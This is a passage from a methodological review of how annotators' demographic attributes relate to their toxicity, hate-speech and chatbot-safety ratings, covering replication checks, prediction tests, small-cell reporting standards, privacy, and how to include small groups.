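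They read the other half of the effects as a sign of variation within groups. But two random halves of one pool differ only by chance, so an effect that survives in just one is either false or too weak to show up in the other. We can't tell which from the overlap alone. If every surviving effect were real and had a two-in-three chance of being detected in each half, 44% of the real effects would survive in both halves and 89% in at least one, which also gives an overlap of one half.

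The only annotator attribute that held up by itself in both halves was "care", the moral questionnaire's score for how much people value protecting the vulnerable. Some crossed effects also held up, including one between living in Egypt and age, and one between living in China and socio-economic status. These depend on few people, because with 21 countries each half has about 100 annotators per country, or roughly 34 in each of three age groups. An interaction between living in Egypt and the number of abusive words held up in only one half.

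This check is easier to pass than a real replication, because both halves came from the same recruiters at the same time. The three CTDP subsets are a harder test, since each has different annotators and different comments. The two annotator attributes that held up in all three were whether the person was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are opinions about the comment and nearly duplicate the rating, since people who want a comment removed will tend to rate it as toxic. Recruiters also can't set quotas for these opinions, because annotators form them only after reading the comment. No demographic attribute held up by itself in all three subsets.

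Maurer and colleagues call their approach quite conservative, especially their rule for deciding which effects survived, and say that other analytical decisions could change the findings. They had to split the larger datasets because of software limits, and they think some effects might have survived if all the data had been analyzed together.

They also left out random slopes, which would let individual annotators respond differently to a property of the text, such as hateful words. Without random slopes, the standard error of an interaction between an attribute and a text property tends to be too small, just as the standard error of a gap is too small without annotator intercepts. Some of the surviving interactions may therefore be less certain than they appear.

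### Two analyses of DICES

Two analyses from the DICES project highlighted different groups. Homan and colleagues emphasised South Asian and East Asian women, along with an effect of education among Indigenous annotators. In the GRASP paper, Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed DICES-350 and found that only the result for White men remained significant after correction. The teams were nearly the same, since all eight people who wrote the first paper also worked on the second.

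| | Homan and colleagues | Prabhakaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All three phases, India and the United States | Third phase, United States only |
| Conversations | 1,340 | 350 |
| Quantity | How unsafe a group's ratings are | How much members agree with one another, relative to outsiders |
| Comparison | Differences from a baseline of White men | The group against everyone else |

The different quantities could explain much of the discrepancy, since a group with an ordinary average rating can still have a high GAI.

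The choice of baseline also affects which groups appear to differ. Homan and colleagues use White men as the baseline in their regression, so the model has no separate coefficient for them, and anything distinctive about them would appear as a difference in the other groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues compare each group with everyone outside it, so their analysis can show a difference specific to White men.

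The samples also only partly overlap, because the third phase supplied 36% of the judgments that Homan and colleagues analysed. Nearly all of their South Asian annotators lived in India. DICES-350 has no annotators there, so it can't confirm or contradict the finding about South Asian women.

These differences could produce both lists without a mistake in either analysis, but so could chance, because the groups are small. DICES-350 has 23 Black and 25 White annotators, so a comparison between them has 80% power only if the gap is at least 0.8 standard deviations of annotators' average ratings. For its nine White men and nine Asian women, the gap must be at least 1.3 standard deviations. The same limit applies to comparisons between a language model's ratings and those of each group when the groups are this size. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) made such comparisons with GPT-4, according to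 Ali and colleagues.

Prabhakaran and colleagues summarise the earlier study as finding no substantial differences by race or gender alone, but differences between groups that combined the two. In their own analysis of DICES-350, no single attribute remained significant after correction, while one combination of race and gender did. The two results agree, but the same 104 people contributed to both, so the second doesn't replicate the first.

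### Gaps reported in other pools

Other studies have reported both gaps and null results, and their methods explain some of the disagreement. Kumar and colleagues had an unusually large pool of 17,280 annotators. According to Homan and colleagues' summary, LGBTQ+ annotators in that study were more likely to rate posts as toxic, and people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to. But Maurer and colleagues report that the regression had no annotator intercepts. Each annotator in the cleaned data gave about 20 ratings. If the correlation among one person's ratings is the same as in POPQUORN, about 0.24, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of 2.4. With so many annotators, some of the gaps may well remain significant, but the original p-values are too small.

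*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) is hard to count as either a positive or a null result because its findings depended on the kind of text. According to Homan and colleagues, annotators' demographics were related to how often they flagged anti-Black posts, but less so for vulgar posts or posts in African American English. Maurer and colleagues cite the paper among studies that found no demographic differences, but also cite its finding that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less toxic.

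In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) compared two regressions on the same 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people as sexist or not. In the regression that treated every label as independent, gender, age, ethnicity, education and region all had significant effects. The effects of gender and age were no longer significant once they added random effects for tweets and annotators. They note that the result for gender matches *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which found no significant gender differences.

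Some effects remained. The odds that Latino annotators would label a tweet as sexist were 0.46 times those for White annotators, and the odds for people with only a high school education were 0.63 times those for people with a bachelor's degree. The largest effects were for Black annotators, whose odds were 5.5 times those for White annotators, and for people living in Africa, whose odds were 0.06 times those for Europeans.

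Those last two estimates are hard to interpret separately. If many of the Black annotators lived in Africa, the two effects could be separated only by using Black annotators elsewhere and non-Black annotators in Africa, who may have been few. Multiplying the unrounded odds ratios gives Black annotators in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of White Europeans, although the coefficient for Black annotators alone suggests higher odds.

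Mohammadi and colleagues also report that demographic factors account for 8% of the variance in labels, but this 8% is the model's residual variance and does not measure the influence of demographics. The paper estimates variances of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language. A logistic regression also has a fixed residual variance of about 3.29, which brings the total to 42.85. The first three make up 92.3% of that total, exactly the share that the paper reports for its random effects, so the remaining 8% is the residual alone. On these estimates, differences between individual annotators account for 13% of the variance.

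Ali and colleagues provide stronger evidence for some gaps. Their regression had an intercept for each of 1,095 annotators, about four times as many people as in the POPQUORN offensiveness task. Each person rated only five chatbot responses, on five qualities each, which is an efficient design for comparing groups. They tested gender, age, politics and ethnicity for each quality, and seven of the 20 combinations were significant. Four of the seven had p-values below 0.001, which would pass a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. (Some attributes have several categories, so the full number of tests is larger.)

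In one reported regression, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Such a percentage normally refers to odds in this kind of regression. If 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 35% of men did.

All the analyses in the table included annotator intercepts. For Maurer and colleagues, "yes" would mean that a main effect survived the horseshoe prior. For the others, it means p < 0.05.

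| What annotators judged | Analysis | Gender | Age | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of comments (POPQUORN) | Maurer and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Hate speech | Maurer and colleagues | No | Only combined with ideology | No |
| Sexism in tweets | Mohammadi and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Toxicity of chatbot responses | Ali and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Helpfulness of chatbot responses | Ali and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
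| Emotional awareness of chatbot responses | Ali and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

No attribute matters in every row, and even within one pool the attribute that matters changes with the question. Low power probably explains some of the null results, and the subject of the texts may explain others. All of Ali and colleagues' prompts concerned gender, which could have made women and men respond differently. But the tweets about sexism, which also concerned gender, showed no clear gender gap. A developer therefore can't assume that a gap found for toxicity will appear for helpfulness, or that a null result for one kind of text will apply to another.

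These studies do not provide a replication rate because they measured different gaps, often with different categories, and several reused the same annotators. To estimate a meaningful rate, researchers would need to choose a set of published gaps in advance and test each with new annotators, the same categories and enough statistical power.

### Predicting people the model has not seen

If annotators' attributes reliably shape their ratings, knowing those attributes should help predict how a new person will rate a text. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five datasets, in which 2,614 annotators gave 147,648 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Three of the five datasets come from POPQUORN and DICES-350, so the test is not fully independent of the studies above.

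They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings from four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the text with the annotator's ID number, or all of these. They also split the data in two ways, testing the model either on new texts rated by annotators in the training data or on ratings by annotators absent from it.

For familiar annotators, adding attributes improved the predictions a little, and adding the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Attributes added almost nothing once the model had the number. For new annotators, predictions using attributes barely improved on those using the text alone.

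To explain the difference, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose combination of four attributes was unique in the test data with people who had a common one. The improvement came mostly from the first group. The model had apparently used the attributes to identify individuals and then relied on what it had learned about each person's habits.

This finding matters for crossed groups because crossing more attributes leaves more cells with only one person, and the average of such a cell can't be distinguished from that person's severity. If the invented study split its 90 cells by four levels of education, it would have 360 cells averaging about three people each, and many could hold only one or two.

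However, a failed prediction check is weak evidence against a gap between group averages. Suppose the true cell averages in the invented study have a standard deviation of 0.2 points (a variance of 0.04). After analysts subtract each reply's average, the variance of a single rating is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.04. Knowing the true average of a person's cell would remove only 4% of this variance, while knowing the person's own average would remove 28%. Gaps between groups could therefore be large enough to interest a developer yet barely change predictions for individuals.

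Orlikowski and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They cite *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024), which found that annotators' characteristics consistently explained less than 10% of the variance in several datasets. They also mention a contrary result from *When the Majority is Wrong*, in which Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted individual ratings better with demographics than with identification numbers or the text alone.

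Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. Their model converts each annotator's full set of attributes into a list of numbers, then adjusts the lists so that people who label texts alike have similar lists. They tested it on the hate speech and toxicity data that Maurer and colleagues also used. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses harmful texts or flags harmless ones. The encoder is the component that turns text into numbers.

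| Task | Encoder | Text alone | Text and attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| Hate speech | RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 |
| Toxicity | Sentence-BERT | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| Toxicity | BERT | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| Toxicity | RoBERTa | 0.613 | 0.645 |

Zhang and Çöltekin emphasise the results with Sentence-BERT, where attributes seem to help a great deal. With the other two encoders, the improvement for hate speech is about 0.01, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. The improvement for toxicity is more consistent, at 0.03 to 0.04. But the text-only model was trained on majority labels and the model with attributes on individual labels, so the attributes may not account for all of the difference.

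The test also lets the model recognise individual annotators, because Zhang and Çöltekin kept the training and test texts separate but not the people who labelled them. Their totals imply that at least 2,262 of the 2,263 annotators in the hate speech test, and at least two-thirds of those in the toxicity test, had also supplied training data. With so many attributes per person, many combinations are probably unique or nearly so. The results therefore do not contradict those of Orlikowski and colleagues, who also found that attributes helped with annotators who also appeared in the training data.

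Zhang and Çöltekin then ask which attributes matter most by checking whether annotators with similar lists of numbers share an attribute more often than chance. Education had the highest ratio in both datasets, at 2.6 and 2.9 times chance. However, the model computes each list from the person's attributes, so people with the same education would tend to have similar lists even if education had no effect on their ratings. Comparing the ratios with those from a model trained on shuffled profiles would show how much of the clustering comes from the ratings.

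A prediction check could be fairer and more sensitive if researchers set aside whole annotators, trained the text-only model on the same individual ratings, and predicted cell averages instead of single ratings. If the invented study set aside three people from each 13-person cell, their average would vary around the true cell average with a variance of 0.265/3 = 0.088. Knowing the true cell averages would then remove 0.04 of the total variance of 0.128 in these three-person averages, or 31%, compared with 4% for single ratings.

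## Deciding what to report, merge or leave unestimated

When a study ends, researchers have to decide which cell averages to publish. Data from new annotators may later confirm or contradict the results, but until then readers have only the published table, so its layout affects what they conclude.

### What to publish with each cell

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a form for recording how people evaluated a language system. It covers the number of evaluators in each subgroup, the methods for measuring effect size and significance, and whether the researchers preregistered the design (filed it publicly before collecting data). However, its question about statistical power covers only the sample of system outputs, so researchers could truthfully report high power for 1,000 replies even if one of their crossed demographic groups contained three people.

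For crossed groups, researchers can use this procedure:

1. Before collecting ratings, write down the cells, the planned comparisons, the regression, and the rules for excluding people and merging cells. Label anything added later as exploratory.
2. For each cell, give the number of people who passed the quality checks and the number who failed them. Give the number of ratings separately.
3. Give the cell's own average and a 95% interval that allows for repeated ratings by the same people. If there is a partially pooled estimate, print it alongside.
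4. State how many comparisons the analysts made, including unpublished ones, and which of them they corrected together.
5. Beside every null result, give the minimum detectable gap, using the same significance threshold as the test.
6. List the cells that the study did not measure.

The threshold in step 5 greatly affects the minimum detectable gap. In the invented study, comparing one cell of 13 with everyone else gives a minimum detectable gap of 0.40 points at the ordinary 5% level, but 0.62 after a Bonferroni correction for 90 tests. Printing 0.40 beside a corrected result would make the study look more sensitive than it was.

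Three invented results show how this affects the wording.

| People in cell | Gap from everyone else | 95% interval | Minimum detectable gap, corrected | What the researchers can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.35 | 0.07 to 0.63 | 0.62 | Possible gap, not significant after correction |
| 13 | 0.05 | −0.23 to 0.33 | 0.62 | No gap found, but one of 0.3 points remains possible |
| 3 | Withheld | Withheld | 1.28 | Not estimated, because only three people took part |

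### Judging someone else's cells

Readers can use the same list to check other people's results. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) measured how much American annotators agreed within and between groups defined by party and gender. One dataset had 2,338 YouTube comments and 726 annotators, and the other had 5,000 comments from CTDP and 803 annotators.

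The reported number of people in each combination of party and gender ranges from 103 to 201 for men and women. Agreement estimates depend on pairs of people who rated the same comments, and even groups this large can have few such pairs. The CTDP comments came in 250 batches of 20, each with at most five annotators. If the 108 Independent men were spread over the batches at random, only about 19 pairs of them would have shared a batch, and their internal agreement of 0.395, the highest in that dataset, would rest on those pairs.

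The results are also sensitive to a few individuals. Republican men had the lowest internal agreement of the 11 groups, at 0.155. After the researchers removed 17 annotators with low quality scores, 12 of them Republicans, the figure rose to 0.372, the second highest. Some increase was likely because the quality score favours people who agree with others, but moving from last place to second is a large change for so few removals.

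The paper's main tables contain 392 results, and the researchers did not correct for false discoveries. They explain that the study is exploratory and that they use p-values only to rank results. That is reasonable, but it means their conclusion that Independents are the most cohesive party group is a hypothesis to test on new annotators.

They also report perfect agreement among annotators of "other" gender on several comments. If these are the five people whose gender the paper lists as "NA", the score probably comes from one person per comment, because a typical comment had only about 20 annotators.

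### How official statistics handle imprecise estimates

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the main US agency for health statistics, has written rules for deciding when a percentage is too imprecise to publish. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set them out as a series of checks:

1. Suppress the percentage if the sample size or the effective sample size is below 30.
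2. Calculate a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes from the exact probabilities of each possible count. Suppress the percentage if the interval is 30 percentage points wide or more.
3. If the interval is wider than 5 points but narrower than 30, suppress the percentage if the width exceeds 130% of the percentage itself.
4. Send the estimate to a reviewer if it is 0% or 100%, or if its variance has fewer than eight degrees of freedom. For a single cell, the degrees of freedom are the number of annotators minus one.

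The table applies these rules to cells in which each person judges one reply.

| People who call the reply unsafe | 95% interval | Width in points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 24 (50%) | 29% to 71% | 42 | Suppress: too few people and too wide |
| 15 of 30 (50%) | 31% to 69% | 37 | Suppress: too wide |
| 24 of 48 (50%) | 35% to 65% | Just under 30 | Publish |
| 27 of 30 (90%) | 73% to 98% | 24 | Publish, with a footnote |
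| 3 of 30 (10%) | 2% to 27% | 24 | Suppress: the width is 244% of the estimate |

An evenly split cell of 24 fails the first two checks. Its interval ranges from a large majority who consider the reply safe to a large majority who consider it unsafe. The result of 27 of 30 would carry a footnote saying that the remaining 10% may be unreliable, because readers can work out that figure by subtraction.

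The same 24 people can pass if the percentage covers many replies. If each judges 50 replies and half of the 1,200 judgments are "unsafe", the invented study's design effect of 13.25 gives an effective sample size of about 91 and an interval a little over 20 points wide. Analysts who treated the judgments as independent would report a width of about 6 points. Readers can check which calculation the analysts used only if the paper gives both the number of people and the number of ratings.

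The 2017 standards have no thresholds for averages, so researchers who use a scale from 1 to 5 must set their own. They could base the threshold on the largest gap they consider plausible. If that gap is about 0.3 points, the interval should extend no more than 0.3 points to either side, which takes 12 people per cell in the invented study.

A fixed cut-off makes more sense for NCHS than for most studies of annotators. Parker and colleagues explain that many of the agency's reports have no room for intervals and contain too many estimates to assess individually. In shorter reports, analysts can publish an estimate that fails the checks if they justify it, get approval and add a footnote. A paper about annotators usually has room for intervals, so researchers can flag many imprecise estimates instead of deleting them. Rules that look stricter do not necessarily lead to fewer published estimates.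 *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, 2022) reports that the 2017 standards generally led the agency to publish more estimates than its earlier criteria had.

### Merging cells after collection

Researchers can also combine a thin cell with a similar one. NCHS analysts sometimes merge subgroups or several years of data when cells are thin. Choosing which cells to combine after seeing the ratings makes false findings more likely.

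Suppose a cell and four neighbouring cells of the same size all have the same true average as everyone else. An analyst could test the first cell alone or merge it with any one of the neighbours, such as the next age group or the other gender. The chance that at least one of these five tests is significant at the 5% level is about 17%. Correcting only for the published test would not fix this.

A safer rule uses only the number of people in a cell, such as "merge with the next younger age group until the cell has at least 12 members". The researchers should write the rule down before collecting data and publish the make-up of every merged cell.

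Some people belong to several categories at once, so no single category fits them. Maurer and colleagues recoded combinations of races to keep the number of categories manageable, and removed annotators who gave more than one sexuality or religion. Pandita and colleagues removed people who reported several political affiliations. Such choices simplify the analysis, but a study of crossed identities should report how many people they affect.

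### The "Other" group in the chatbot study

Homan and colleagues had seven people in the racial category "Other". One had chosen that label, two had preferred not to state their race, and four were Middle Eastern or North African. The researchers merged the last four into the category to protect their anonymity.

This group had the largest of the seven racial coefficients in the main model with interactions. The paper describes the group as 2.6 times more likely than White annotators to give an answer other than "safe", and calls the difference robust. But the 95% interval runs from 0.89 to 8.28, which includes 1, the value for no difference. In the model without interactions, the estimate is 1.67, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.30.

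The 2.6 is another exponentiated probit coefficient, so it does not mean that an answer is 2.6 times as likely. In the model with interactions, it compares only men with a college education in the first phase. For a typical conversation, White men in this group have about a 9% chance of answering "unsafe". The estimate for the "Other" men is about 35%, but the interval for their coefficient corresponds to a range of 7% to 78%.

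The paper calls the difference "robust", citing a 96% probability that it is positive and an 89% probability that it is large. Neither is strong evidence here. Even if no racial group differed from White annotators, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one of seven independent coefficients reached 96%. A coefficient can also have a sizeable probability of being large just because its interval is wide. For East Asian annotators with "other" education, the estimated interaction is almost exactly zero, with an interval from −3.0 to 3.1, yet its estimated probability of being large is 39%.

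The estimate can describe the seven people, who seem to have flagged more conversations than comparable White annotators. It could also be a reason to recruit more Middle Eastern and North African annotators. But it cannot show what those groups think, because three of the seven may belong to neither and a few severe individuals could account for the result. It also cannot be properly replicated, since the next study's "Other" category will contain a different mix of people.

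Analysts can keep such a category in the regression without interpreting its coefficient. Its members' ratings then still help to estimate how harmful each conversation is. Homan and colleagues instead grouped their ten Indigenous annotators into one category, partly for privacy. They acknowledged that combining people as varied as Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders probably obscures differences in language and culture. This category is also broad, but other researchers can at least recruit for it again.

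### Privacy in small cells

An estimate can be precise enough to publish and still reveal too much about the people whose data it summarizes. The NCHS standards apply only to estimates that have already met separate confidentiality requirements.

Crossing attributes makes people easier to identify. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that remove personal details from text, notes that rare values and unusual combinations carry the most risk. For example, a 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one.

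*Statistical anonymity* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2022) describes k-anonymity, a common protection, as a way to prevent re-identification in applications that cannot tolerate added noise. It requires every person in the released data to share their listed attributes with at least k − 1 others. It doesn't protect an opinion shared by everyone in a cell. If all five members of a cell call a joke about their religion harmless, anyone who knows that a particular person was in the cell also knows that person's answer.

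Averages can also reveal individual ratings. In a cell of two, each member can work out the other's average from the cell average and their own. Withholding a cell may not help if the table also includes totals. With equal allocation, the invented study has 120 Indian women in nine cells. If the researchers publish the women's overall average, the cell sizes and eight of the cell averages, readers can calculate the ninth. To prevent this, the researchers would have to withhold a second cell average or the overall average.

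The risk of identifying annotators depends on who they are and what the task is. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual annotations under random identifiers usually carries little risk in medicine, where most annotators are professionals who have consented. That argument is weaker for a dataset that lists each person's politics, age and nationality beside their reactions to political or religious jokes. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgments about faces, includes each annotator's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity. Its creators obtained consent to publish this information and replaced the platform's identifiers with random ones. This removes the direct link to an account, but a rare combination of attributes may still identify someone.

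Other researchers still need an identifier for each annotator, so a reasonable compromise is to publish the ratings with random identifiers and broad demographic categories, and to give the detailed categories only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

### Whether precision rules silence small groups

A minimum cell size removes the smallest groups first, an effect much like the one Crenshaw criticised in the Hughes Helicopters case. Readers may take a missing row to mean that the group has no distinctive concerns, and a developer may then act only on the views of larger groups.

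If the invented study required 30 people per cell, as NCHS does for percentages of people, none of its 90 cells would qualify under any of the controlled allocations considered earlier. Meeting that minimum in every cell would take 2,700 annotators and about $61,000 in pay.

Small groups may also notice harms that others miss. Pandita and colleagues consider recruiting extra Independents because their ratings agree comparatively well with those of other groups. But they warn against this when the content is likely to contain coded insults, since most people may not recognise an insult aimed at a marginal group.

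Lowering the threshold would add more groups to the table without improving their estimates. In a cell of three annotators, one severe annotator could make the whole group seem easily offended, and one lenient annotator could lead a developer to dismiss the group's complaints. Researchers have better ways to include small groups.

**Targeted oversampling** works when the researchers can name a few groups in advance. Raising two cells from 12 people to 48 takes 72 more annotators and $1,620 in pay, plus the cost of finding them.

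**Repeated collection** spreads recruitment over time. Four rounds of 12 new people would also reach 48 and halve the standard error of the cell average, from 0.149 to 0.074 points. The researchers would have to keep the instructions and categories the same and check whether opinions had changed between rounds.

**Pooling across studies** uses people whom other teams have already recruited, but its benefit depends on how similar the studies are. Suppose three studies each compare a cell of 12 with a large pool. If they all measure the same gap, their average has a standard error of about 0.09 points. If the true gaps vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error rises to about 0.12. Maurer and colleagues found that patterns differed considerably between datasets, so analysts shouldn't assume that the gap is constant.

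**Interviews and written explanations** can show what a small group notices without estimating how common the reaction is. If one annotator explains that a phrase is a coded insult, other members of the group or experts can check the claim, however few people raised it. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset about indirect expressions of self-harm, uses three clinicians and three peer-support workers, who all labelled the same 30 cases and wrote notes explaining ambiguities. The researchers built a separate automated profile for each practitioner instead of averaging the answers, so their disagreements stay visible. They state that the panel does not represent the full diversity of either profession.

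When none of these is possible, researchers should keep the group's row in the table and mark it "not measured". A cell with a wide interval and a cell where they looked for a gap and found none should each have its own wording.

### Whether cells describe individuals

The opposite objection is that demographic cells reveal little about individuals, however many people are in them. Treating a group's average as each member's opinion is an example of the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) argues that knowing more about annotators is sometimes irrelevant to modelling their ratings and may violate their privacy. *When the Majority is Wrong* also warns against treating a group as uniform, but adds that predicted opinions are no substitute for recruiting minority annotators.

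The invented study can illustrate how much a cell's members overlap with everyone else. Suppose the cell's true average severity is 0.3 points higher than everyone else's, and individual severity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in both groups. About 27% of the cell's members are then more lenient than the average outsider, and a randomly chosen member is more severe than a randomly chosen outsider only about 66% of the time.

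This is a good reason not to adjust a chatbot for one user based on the average of that user's cell. It is a weaker objection to measuring the average, because a developer may need to know whether a reply offends one group more often than another. Researchers can make misreading less likely by publishing the spread of individual averages beside each cell average. Recruiting 400 people for the cell instead of 13 would make the estimate of the gap much more precise, but about 27% of the cell's members would still be more lenient than the average outsider.
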